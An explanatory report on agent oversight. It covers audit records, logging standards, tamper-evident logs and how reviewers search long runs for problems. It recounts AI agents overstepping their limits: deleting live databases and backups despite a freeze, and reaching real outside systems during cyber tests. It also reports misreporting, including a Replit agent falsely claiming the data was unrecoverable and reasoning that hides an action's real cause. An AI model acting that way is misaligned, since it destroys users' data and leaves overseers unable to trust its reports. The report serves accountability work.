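In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a company's live database even though the company had told it to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app with the agent. According to SaaStr, he had declared a freeze and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The database contained records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

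Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries returned nothing. The agent produced this explanation after the deletion, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work and, according to SaaStr, claimed that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Both claims were false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The rollback function covered "any database changes and AI conversation context", according to a description that The Stack quoted at the time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that backups and a one-click restore existed, according to TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database*.

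SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have been guessing. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what it said. An operator in his position should look for the backups directly before anyone writes new data.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. The app used a single database for both development and live data, and the agent could write to it throughout. In response, Replit separated the two and restricted the agent to the development copy by default. Its current documentation says the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

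The separation has made a full rollback more complicated. According to Replit's page on data recovery, returning to a checkpoint restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory together, but never the live database. The user can restore the live database separately, by default to any second of the past seven days. To return the code and the live database to the same moment, the user has to restore the database, return to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again. Doing only part of this may leave code that doesn't fit the data. Restoring the live database also removes whatever customers have entered since the chosen moment.

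Backups can reverse an agent's deletion only if the agent can't delete them too. In April 2026 a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 erased the startup PocketOS's live database with one call to its cloud provider, Railway. The call required no confirmation and also erased the backups, which were on the same storage volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data. Days later it restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of keeping deleted data for 48 hours, Tom's Hardware reported.

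## What should a record of an agent's actions contain?

A backup can bring back a database that an agent deleted, but nobody can learn from the backup why the agent deleted it. For that they need a record of the run. The reviewer who reads it may be an engineer, an auditor or a lawyer, and usually wasn't there at the time. For any important step, the reviewer will want to know:

1. What did the agent do?
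2. What did it know at the time?
3. Which instruction and which permission covered the action?
4. What changed outside the agent and its harness?
5. What followed from it?

### From questions to fields

A record of an agent's actions should contain identifiers for the run and the step, the time, the exact tool call and the tool's raw result. The agent's own report cannot replace these, because agents in Li's experiment usually reported success even when they had duplicated an action. The record should also include the versions of the model and the harness, because a change in either can change what the agent does.

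To answer the second question, the record must contain the whole input that the harness built for the step. In the support queue example, a reviewer who opened the saved input for step 2,000 would see that the ban on emailing customers was no longer in the context. If the agent relies on stored notes, the record must also identify which version the agent read. It should give the source of each important fact, such as the step in which the agent found it on a web page.

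The record needs two fields to answer the third question, because a login may let an agent do far more than anyone asked of it. If a person approved the action, the record should contain the exact request that person saw, since the agent may later have sent a different one.

To answer the fourth question, the record should give the affected value before and after the change, or a receipt such as a bank's transaction number. Recording only the command isn't enough, because it may have failed without an error message or changed more than the agent intended.

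The harness can't record an answer to the fifth question in a field, because the consequences haven't happened yet when it writes the record. Instead, each later record must refer to the records it depends on, so that a reviewer can search for references to a step and follow them forward.

### The renamed account as a record

The table below fills in these fields for the step in which an agent in a simulated company renamed its chat account. The task, the administrator's login and the new name come from the published log. The other details are fictional.

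| Field | Content | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | run-7/step-12/tool-1 | What followed? (later records refer to it) |
| Run and parent step | run-7, step-12 | What did the agent do? |
| Time | 10:07:31 to 10:07:33 UTC, March 4, 2025 | What did the agent do? |
| Versions | Model: example-model-2025-02-01; harness: 0.9.2 | What did the agent do? |
| Tool call | On the user administration page, set the name of account u-001 to "Alex Turner" and save | What did the agent do? |
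| Raw result | "User saved" | What did the agent do? |
| Input | input-12, complete text, 9,400 tokens | What did it know? |
| Stored state | Agent's notes, version 3 | What did it know? |
| Provenance | "Alex Turner": user's task, step 0. Account u-001: current login, step 11 | What did it know? |
| Instruction | Ask Alex Turner where the repository is, copy it and start the server | What covered the action? |
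| Permission | Administrator's login; no approval requested | What covered the action? |
| External effect | User directory, name of u-001: "Administrator" before, "Alex Turner" after | What changed outside? |

The tool call by itself looks like routine administration. The reviewer has to compare the external effect with the instruction to see that nobody had asked for a change to the user directory. The permission field shows why the system accepted the change. The provenance field lists no search of the directory, so the agent took the name from the task without checking which account belonged to Alex Turner.

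When the agent later messages the wrong colleague, the record of that step should link to the record of the renaming if the renaming influenced it. But it is hard to know which earlier steps influenced a decision. The harness can automatically record which results were in the model's input. These links are reliable but reveal little about causes, because an input of 100,000 tokens may contain hundreds of earlier results. The harness can also ask the model which facts it used. The resulting links are more specific but may be wrong. The record should distinguish the two kinds of link so that a reviewer doesn't mistake a claim by the model for an observation by the harness.

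### Why a chat log loses causes

Monitoring software usually divides work into spans. A span is the record of one operation, with its start, its end and the identifier of the larger operation that it belongs to. The spans of a run therefore form a tree:

- Run 7: find the repository and start the server
  - Step 12
    - Model call: choose an action
    - Tool call: rename the account
  - Step 13
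    - Model call: choose an action
    - Tool call: send the question to a colleague

A chat log lists events in a single sequence, which is enough when one agent does one thing at a time. But if an agent starts three searches at once, or hands parts of the task to two other agents, a reader can't tell from the order of the answers which request produced each one.

Shared memory causes a worse problem. Suppose one agent researches suppliers, another places orders, and both use the same notes. On Monday the first agent copies an outdated price from a web page into note 31. On Wednesday the second agent reads the note and places an order at that price. Only the first agent's chat log contains the web page, and it doesn't contain the order. A reviewer who has only the second agent's log sees the price without its source and may conclude that the ordering agent invented it.

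The record needs an additional link from the reading of the note to the writing of it. A tree of spans doesn't provide this link, because each span has only one parent and the two agents' spans belong to different trees. Documentation from Latitude, which sells monitoring software, describes separate spans for searching and updating a memory, with identifiers for the memory store and the entry that a reviewer can use to match the two operations. If a third agent may have edited the note on Tuesday, the reviewer also needs the note's version number.

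A reviewer can also use such links to start from note 31 and list every run that read it after Monday. This would reveal any other orders based on the same wrong price, which someone may still be able to cancel.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data so that tools from different companies can exchange it. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of an agent's operations and their fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the start of an agent's work, including the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model and the number of tokens. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers tool calls and document searches.

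By default, these conventions leave out most of what a reviewer needs to answer the second question. Software that follows them should not save instructions, inputs or outputs unless a developer turns on that setting, because the text is often large and sensitive. It should not save the arguments and results of tool calls by default either. With the default settings, a reviewer of the renamed-account run might learn that the agent used the user administration tool at 10:07 but not what it changed.

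For systems in production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span. That version of the document still listed a common format for these references as future work.

Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of their traces. A sample of one run in ten is enough to measure how long tool calls take, but any given run has a 90% chance of being missing. OpenTelemetry therefore advises programs that upload the text to separate storage to do so whether or not the span is sampled.

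The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a blog post from the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. They now also cover planning and memory operations, but as of August 21 they still had the status "Development" and no official release. A company that adopts them should record which version it used, or a later reviewer may misread the fields.

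### The Agent Audit Trail

OpenTelemetry's conventions grew out of software monitoring, whereas *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format specifically for audits. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual submission, not an adopted standard. Its second version appeared in August 2026 and expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

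Every record in this format has 12 mandatory fields. Eight of them identify the record, the session, the agent and the agent's version, and give the time, the type of action, its details and its outcome. Two more link the record to the previous one. The last two show how thoroughly the system had verified the agent's identity and whether the harness wrote the record before, during or after the action. The name of the model is optional, though a reviewer probably couldn't explain an agent's behavior without it.

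The two formats answer the five questions differently:

| Question | OpenTelemetry | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Tool name; arguments and result only if a developer turns them on | Tool name; hashes of the arguments and result |
| What did it know? | Model name; full input only if a developer turns it on | Hash of the input and model name, both optional |
| What covered the action? | No field in the tool-call span | Whether a check allowed or denied it; the policy is optional |
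| What changed outside? | The tool's result, if turned on | An outcome such as "success" or "failure" |
| What followed from it? | Tree of spans | Sequence of records, with some links between them |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always produces the same code, and finding a different text that produces it is practically impossible. A reviewer who is given a text can use the hash to check whether it is the original, but can't recover the original from the hash. To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records, and requires companies that want to keep them to use a separate system.

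In one of the draft's examples, an agent transfers £500 in a session of six records, which include a sanctions check, the decision to approve the payment and the payment itself. A reviewer can see the amount but not the recipient, because the payment's details appear only as a hash. If the separate system has deleted the originals, the reviewer can't establish who received the money.

The word "parent" also means something different in each format. In a tree of spans, the parent is the operation that a span belongs to. In Sharif's format, it is the previous record in the session, whatever that was. A session can't branch, so agents that work in parallel need separate sessions. Some records also contain more informative links, from a tool's response to the call and from an action to the decision that authorized it.

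The draft's best feature is probably its rule that, in a system European law classifies as high-risk, the software must write one record before any action that changes external state and another afterward. As with the durable log for retrying payments, a first record without a second means the outcome is uncertain. But the timing field only shows when the record's writer claims to have written it. In the payment example, a record supposedly written before the sanctions check already contains the check's duration, 145 milliseconds.

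### Rebuilding a run from its log

A log can be more than a description of the run. In event sourcing, a method from ordinary software engineering, the program saves every change as an event and computes the current state from the list of events. If *s*ₙ is the state after *n* events and *e*ₙ is the latest event, then

*s*ₙ = *f*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

where *f* is a fixed rule for applying an event. An account with a deposit of $1,000 and a payment of $400 has a balance of $600, and anyone with the list can also work out the balance before the payment. In the same way, a reviewer can reconstruct an agent's notes as they were at step 1,200. To save time, the harness can store the complete state every few hundred steps and apply only the events since then.

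The events have to contain results as well as commands. If an event contains only the command "convert the invoice to dollars at today's rate", the rebuilt state will depend on the day someone rebuilds it. Rebuilding the state from the log also misses changes that bypass the log, such as a correction an employee makes directly in a file. Comparing the rebuilt state with the real one can reveal such gaps.

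To replay a run, the harness goes through it again but receives the recorded output whenever it would call the model or a tool. The replay changes nothing outside the harness, and the reviewer can see the input the harness gave the model at each step. If the harness builds a different input from the one on record, either its code has changed or the log is incomplete.

Rerunning an agent means calling the model again, which may produce a different answer because of random word choice or hardware rounding. Some providers accept a seed, a number that controls the random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry, requests with the same seed are only "more likely" to return the same result. The provider may also have withdrawn the model or changed which version a general model name refers to.

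A replay is therefore the right way to establish what happened, while reruns can help explain why. Suppose a reviewer restarts the agent 20 times from the input it had just before the renaming, and it renames the account in 12 of those runs. The reviewer then adds to that input the result of a directory search that lists the right account for Alex Turner, and the agent renames the account in 2 of 20 more runs. This would be good evidence that the missing information contributed to the mistake.

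One rerun with the search result and one without it would prove very little. If the agent renamed the account half the time regardless of the search result, the two reruns would still end differently half the time. Reruns must also take place in a copy of the environment. Otherwise, rerunning the agent to investigate a mistaken payment could send the payment again.

### How much space does a complete record need?

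Companies often cite storage as a reason for not keeping the model's inputs. Suppose that a run has 5,000 model calls, each with 100,000 tokens of context, and that a token takes up about four bytes. Storing every input whole requires

5,000 × 100,000 × 4 bytes = 2 billion bytes

or about 2 gigabytes. A thousand such runs a day would fill 2 terabytes.

Nearly all of this is repetition, because most of each input was already in the previous one. If every step adds 250 tokens, the run contains only 1.25 million tokens of new text, or 5 megabytes. The harness can save each piece of text once, under its hash, and record each input as a list of hashes.

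The lists themselves can become surprisingly large. An input of 100,000 tokens made of 250-token pieces has 400 of them, and a common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so each list takes 12.8 kilobytes. For 5,000 calls, that comes to 64 megabytes, far more than the text. The solution is to record only what changed since the previous input, with a complete new list after each compaction:

| Method | Approximate space |
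|---|---|
| Every input whole | 2,000 MB |
| Each piece of text once, with a full list for every input | 69 MB |
| Each piece of text once, with only the changes to the list | 5 MB |

By comparison, Sharif estimates that a record with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes. With two records per step, one for the tool call and one for the response, the 5,000 steps would need 8 to 20 megabytes. The full text would take less space than the records describing it, so storage is a poor reason to leave the text out.

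Records take up more space when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. If each step adds a new 200-kilobyte screenshot, a run of 5,000 steps produces a gigabyte of images, and storing identical pieces only once saves little space.

### Personal data

Privacy is a better reason for caution about complete logs. An agent that answers customers receives their names, complaints and perhaps medical or financial details. A complete log copies all of this to another place, where more people may be able to read it.

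The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends removing personal information before storing a record. This is clearly right for passwords and access keys, because a reviewer needs to know which key the agent used but never needs the key itself.

Names are harder to filter. If a filter replaced every name in the renamed-account run with "[NAME]", the record would show that the agent was supposed to ask [NAME], renamed its account [NAME] and wrote to [NAME]. Nobody could tell that the message had gone to the wrong person. The filter should give each person a consistent pseudonym, such as Person 1 or Person 2. The company can keep the list of real names separately, restrict access to it, and delete it before the log.

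Sharif acknowledges that a record may contain personal data in hashed form. Hashing protects long documents well but not short text such as a ten-digit phone number, because a computer can hash all ten billion possible numbers within minutes and find the one that matches.

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased, which conflicts with the aim of keeping a log unchanged. Sharif proposes replacing a deleted record with a tombstone, which keeps the original's identifier, time and position and states the reason for the deletion. The tombstone may also keep a hash of the deleted content, so that someone can later prove the content existed. Hashing a phone number would largely defeat the purpose of deleting it, because someone could recover the number by hashing possible numbers until one matched.

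How long to keep a log depends on what people use it for. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for logs that developers use to find bugs, 30 to 90 days for investigating incidents, and one to seven years for legal and regulatory purposes. A company that follows this scheme must decide which group the model's inputs belong to. If it treats them as debugging data, it will delete them within two weeks, but a customer may not notice a wrong payment until the end of the quarter.

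### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this is often the most readable part of a record. It can show a reviewer that an agent misread a date or decided to ignore a warning. When agents gave suppliers false prices, Andon Labs used their reasoning to tell lies from mistakes. AWS includes a "decision rationale" among its standard fields, whereas Sharif's format has only an optional hash of the reasoning.

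The written reasoning may be incomplete because some providers return only a summary and a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

A model's written reasoning isn't always the cause of its actions. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but they justified it with other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are long obsolete, but the experiment illustrates why a plausible explanation doesn't prove what caused an action. A reviewer who wants stronger evidence can edit the reasoning, rerun the step many times and see whether the action changes.

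An explanation that an agent gives after the event, such as the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked, is even weaker evidence. A record should therefore distinguish reasoning produced before an action from explanations given afterwards. It should also note whether the harness removed the reasoning from later inputs, because a later step can't have relied on text that was no longer in the model's input.

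If the reasoning and the actions disagree, the actions are usually better evidence of what happened. An agent may write that it will check the user directory but never check it. A reviewer can confirm that the check is missing from the tool calls, which the harness records independently of what the model writes.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems include certain uses listed in Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants, and certain safety-related products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that runs errands in an office chat would probably not qualify as high-risk.

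Article 12 requires that these systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. The article doesn't prescribe a format or mention prompts, tool calls or reasoning.

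The EU AI Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. As datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains, their logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The compliance checklist in Sharif's draft presents these requirements as if they applied to all high-risk systems.

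Articles 19 and 26 set how long the logs must be kept. Article 19 applies to providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system, as the appliedAI Institute notes. A company that relies on the 30-to-90-day logs in the AWS scheme to meet these duties will delete them too early.

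None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that the European Union adopted in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for Annex III and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

The technical standards that would fill in the details aren't finished either. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, had just reached the final-draft stage in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events.

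The German engineering association VDE explains that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international standard and adds requirements tied to the AI Act, including how companies should identify the events worth logging. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists May 30, 2027, as the planned publication date. If the committee meets that date, companies will have about six months to apply the standard before the first duties take effect.

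## How can a reviewer know that the record is complete and unaltered?

A company whose agent has paid the wrong supplier may be tempted to edit the log before an investigator sees it, and so may an attacker who has taken over the agent's server. A bug can also drop entries without anyone intending it. A reviewer therefore needs to establish four properties of a record, each of which requires its own protection:

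| Property | How it can fail | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Entries are unaltered | Someone changes a saved payment from $24,000 to $2,400 | Hashes that link the entries, with regular copies of the latest hash sent to an outside party |
| No entry is missing | The harness records only three of four emails | Comparison with the mail server's own log |
| The party named wrote each entry | An agent records an approval in a manager's name | A digital signature that only the manager can produce |
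| Entries are true | The harness records a failed test as passed | A separate observation of the test |

Careful reading is a poor substitute for these protections. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one careful alteration to each of 115 records of agents' runs. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but 42% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

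### Hash chains

Hashes, the short codes computed from a text, can link the entries of a log. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different code. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. If *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n* and *H* is the hash function, then

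*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Three entries in a payment log might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice 1041 approved | none | 7c1a |
| 2 | $24,000 paid to supplier | 7c1a | e05b |
| 3 | Invoice 1041 closed | e05b | 29d4 |

Suppose someone changes the amount in entry 2 to $2,400. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, b318, but entry 3 still contains e05b, so a reviewer who recomputes the hashes finds a mismatch. To hide the change, the forger has to put b318 into entry 3, which changes the hash of entry 3, and then update every later entry in the same way.

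Anyone who can write to the whole log can change an entry and recalculate the hashes from that point on, since a computer can calculate thousands of hashes in well under a second. The altered log then contains a false history but still forms a valid chain. Removing the last entry is even easier, because the entries before it already form a valid chain.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events without recomputing the later hashes. Checking the hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried, all except the last entry. It detected none of the ten forks, in which two versions of the log share a beginning and then differ, so that the log's owner can show different histories to different people.

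A chain also protects only what goes into the hashes. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a log format for agents in which each hash covers fields such as the tool's name, the cost and the time, but not the tool's inputs or outputs. Someone could change the recorded recipient of a payment, and the log would still pass its own check.

### Checkpoints outside the operator's control

Regularly sending checkpoints to an outside party makes a rewritten chain detectable. Each checkpoint contains the number of entries in the log and the latest hash. The log's operator signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, so the operator can't easily deny having issued the checkpoint. If an auditor holds the signed checkpoint "3 entries, 29d4", a rewritten log will produce a different hash at entry 3, and a shortened log will have too few entries.

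Signing each entry separately isn't enough, because someone can delete or reorder individually signed records without leaving a trace, as Mih (2026) points out in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*. The process must also involve an independent outside party. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if a company keeps an append-only log within its own systems, reviewers still have to trust the company.

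A checkpoint protects only the entries that precede it. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect entries on a machine that rarely connects to a trusted one. The machine uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for each entry. It then hashes the key to get the next one and destroys the old key. The trusted machine has the first key, so it can recompute all the others.

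An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Since nobody can run the hash function backward, the attacker can't forge the first 500 entries. The attacker can delete them, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion the next time it receives the log. As Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge, no such method protects entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the compromised machine records.

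### Merkle trees

To check an early entry in a hash chain against a recent checkpoint, a reviewer has to follow the chain through all the later entries. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries, A to D, the calculation is

*h*(AB) = *H*(*h*(A), *h*(B))

*h*(CD) = *H*(*h*(C), *h*(D))

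root = *H*(*h*(AB), *h*(CD))

A reviewer who has entry C and a checkpoint containing the root needs only two more hashes, *h*(D) and *h*(AB). The reviewer computes *h*(C) from the entry, combines it with *h*(D) to get *h*(CD), combines that with *h*(AB), and compares the result with the root. The other entries can stay confidential.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that with 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a given event is in the log, while the paper's tree needs 3 kilobytes.

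Crosby and Wallach assumed that the log's operator might be dishonest, so their tree also lets auditors verify that a newer version of the log extends an older one. For example, if a log grows from four entries to seven, an auditor with the old root needs only one more hash, covering the three new entries, to compute the new root. But Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected in a log that nobody examines.

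Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, uses essentially the same tree for the certificates that browsers rely on to identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) warns that a misbehaving log can still show different versions of itself to different users. To prevent this, some logs use witnesses, outside parties that countersign a checkpoint after verifying that it is consistent with earlier ones. Users can require signatures from several witnesses before trusting the log. However, witnesses don't check the content of the entries, as transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains.

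### Separating the agent from its log

The harness or the tool server, not the agent, should write the log, and the agent's credentials should not allow it to change or delete entries. An agent that can write to the log's storage could erase the log by accident, as the PocketOS agent erased the backups.

The same rule applies to signing keys. In the first version of Sharif's proposed audit format, signatures are optional and use the agent's own private key. If software running as the agent can read that key, whoever takes over the agent can sign a false history. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by keeping the log and the permission checks on another machine and giving the agent's software no keys.

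Approvals need particular care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao, 2026) presents a hypothetical case in which an agent emails a document to a journalist. The agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's name, but the agent's own chat interface wrote that entry, and the company's authorization server has no record of an approval. The entry shows only that the interface registered a confirmation from that account. An approval that the server had issued before the email was sent, naming the recipient and the attachment's hash, would have been much better evidence, though it still wouldn't show whether the employee had understood the request.

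A log that the agent cannot access can still be wrong if the harness that writes it is unreliable. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They also added a hash chain to the programming tool aider and made aider write false records. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, including 14 where the record left out a reply from the model and 14 where the record included a made-up sentence.

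Harnesses can also lose entries without anyone tampering with the record. SWE-agent, a research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model requested several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It left out replies for this reason or one other in 19 of 28 unmodified runs, and the resulting records looked complete.

### Comparison with outside records

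Yue Zhao gives another invented example. An agent's signed, hash-chained log lists three external emails with attachments in March, but the company's mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, lists four.

No check of the agent's log alone could have revealed this, because the log, its signatures and its checkpoints would have been the same if the agent had sent only three emails. Yue Zhao proves more generally that a reviewer who has only the records of the party under review can never establish that no violation is missing from them. By contrast, *Mandato* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing signed permissions, says that the system's log and checkpoints let an auditor verify completeness without trusting the operator. The log and checkpoints can show that nobody removed an entry after a checkpoint, but not that every action was logged.

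A reviewer should make the comparison in both directions. Looking up each logged email in the gateway's records shows whether it was sent, and looking up each email in the gateway's records shows whether any are missing from the log. The same method works with bank statements and the version history of a code repository. Matching entries is easier if both records include a common identifier, such as a payment's idempotency key.

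A reviewer can't tell from the discrepancy alone whether the agent sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log lost the entry, or a person used the same account. The reviewer would need other evidence, such as the gateway's record of which program sent the email. Many actions also leave no outside record. For example, a bank records payments but not the documents an agent read before making them.

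Dai and colleagues built a second record outside the harness to cover more of what an agent does. One part logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another logged the programs the agent started and the files it changed. A program compared this second record with the harness's own. In runs with GPT-5.5, the comparison, using rules fixed in advance, caught 64 of 66 planted alterations. It reported no additions or changes in 84 unaltered records.

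A model that knew the rules then tried to insert fabrications that would pass the comparison. It failed in all 65 attempts with new text but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. A one-line change to the rules fixed this flaw. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method's performance on runs of thousands of steps is unknown.

The operator could still rewrite the ledger, but the model provider keeps its own copies of the calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved all 708 copies for these runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly.

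### Intact logs can be false

The most serious objection to tamper-evident logs is that they can preserve a false account. Stone concedes that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain. Even a harness that works correctly can record false information, such as an outdated price that the agent read on a web page.

Dai and colleagues tested an especially difficult case, in which the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model or the log received it. The ledger's copy of the conversation with the model therefore contained the false result too. But the ledger had separately recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred. Such independent evidence is available for a test or a payment, but rarely for a claim such as "the customer agreed to the change".

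### Keys, delays and deletion

Computing and storing the hashes takes very little time and space. In the prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, recording an event typically took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. At that rate, recording 5,000 events takes about a quarter of a second.

More frequent checkpoints cost more but leave less of the record exposed, because an attacker can rewrite whatever has happened since the last one. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. At one event per second, a checkpoint every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds exposed. At that interval, they estimate that 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With a checkpoint every 1,000 events, the cost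 on the cheaper network falls to $0.23, but the exposed period grows to about 17 minutes. Companies that already agree on an auditor or a timestamping service may not need a blockchain.

Operators also have to protect their signing keys and keep the log running without mistakes. Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025 in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, 16 of them fatal to the log. Only one was due to a stolen key. In six cases, a log issued a receipt for a certificate it never added. Ayer recommends withholding the receipt until the log has stored a new signed root, which makes each submission slower but safer.

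Strict checks can also make accidental damage impossible to repair. In 2021 a single bit flipped in one of the hashes of a large certificate log. According to *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021), fixing the log would have required finding a text that matched the damaged hash, which is practically impossible.

Operators usually store the content separately and put only its hash in the log, so they can keep the log permanently and still delete personal data when required. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the content and erases it when the retention period ends. The chain remains valid because it never included the encrypted content. Replacing an entry with a tombstone, a marker that the entry was deleted, is riskier. In the first version of Sharif's format, the tombstone's hash doesn't match the one recorded in the next entry, so the reviewer's software has to accept a hash stored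 in the tombstone itself. Someone could use a tombstone to hide an embarrassing entry, so the reviewer should ask for separate evidence that the deletion was authorized.

Short content, such as a phone number, is still easy to guess from its hash. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the guidelines say that plain hashes generally don't give enough protection. The hash should also cover a secret key or a salt, which is a random value that the company stores with the content outside the blockchain. Once the company deletes the content and the salt, nobody can guess the content from the hash, provided the salt was long enough and no copy of it survives.

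## How can people review a record of millions of words?

A long Vending-Bench 2 run can contain 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 5,000 hours to read it all, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

Reading a random sample saves less time than one might expect. If a share *q* of the steps is bad, a sample of *n* steps contains at least one of them with probability

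1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If one step in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer has to draw about 3,000 steps at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad step. In a run of 5,000 steps with exactly five bad ones, a reviewer who never draws the same step twice needs about 2,250, or nearly half the run. If only one step matters, the reviewer has to read 95% of the run for a 95% chance of drawing it, and then has to recognize it. Sampling is useful for estimating how common a frequent problem is, but to find a rare one, reviewers need a way to choose which steps to read.

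### Starting from the damage

The best place to start is often the steps that had external effects, because there are few of them. In the renamed-account run, only two steps had external effects, and both were mistakes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test on July 28, 2026, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Investigators traced the transfers to agents that had acted against real people and organizations. The institute then scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, close to four million messages, for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

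A search can only find incidents in the records it covers. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access. It found three cases of unauthorized access to outside systems, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). But the scan had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

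Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. This is only moderate evidence that there were no more. A scan that catches half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

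A reviewer can start from a harmful effect and work backward through the links in the record. If each step depends on three earlier ones, a reviewer who goes back five links will reach at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 steps, about 7% of a run of 5,000. The number is much larger if the links include everything in the model's input. This method can also miss omissions. For example, the links from a mistaken payment lead to the notes the agent read, but not to the supplier's email it never opened.

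### Comparing runs

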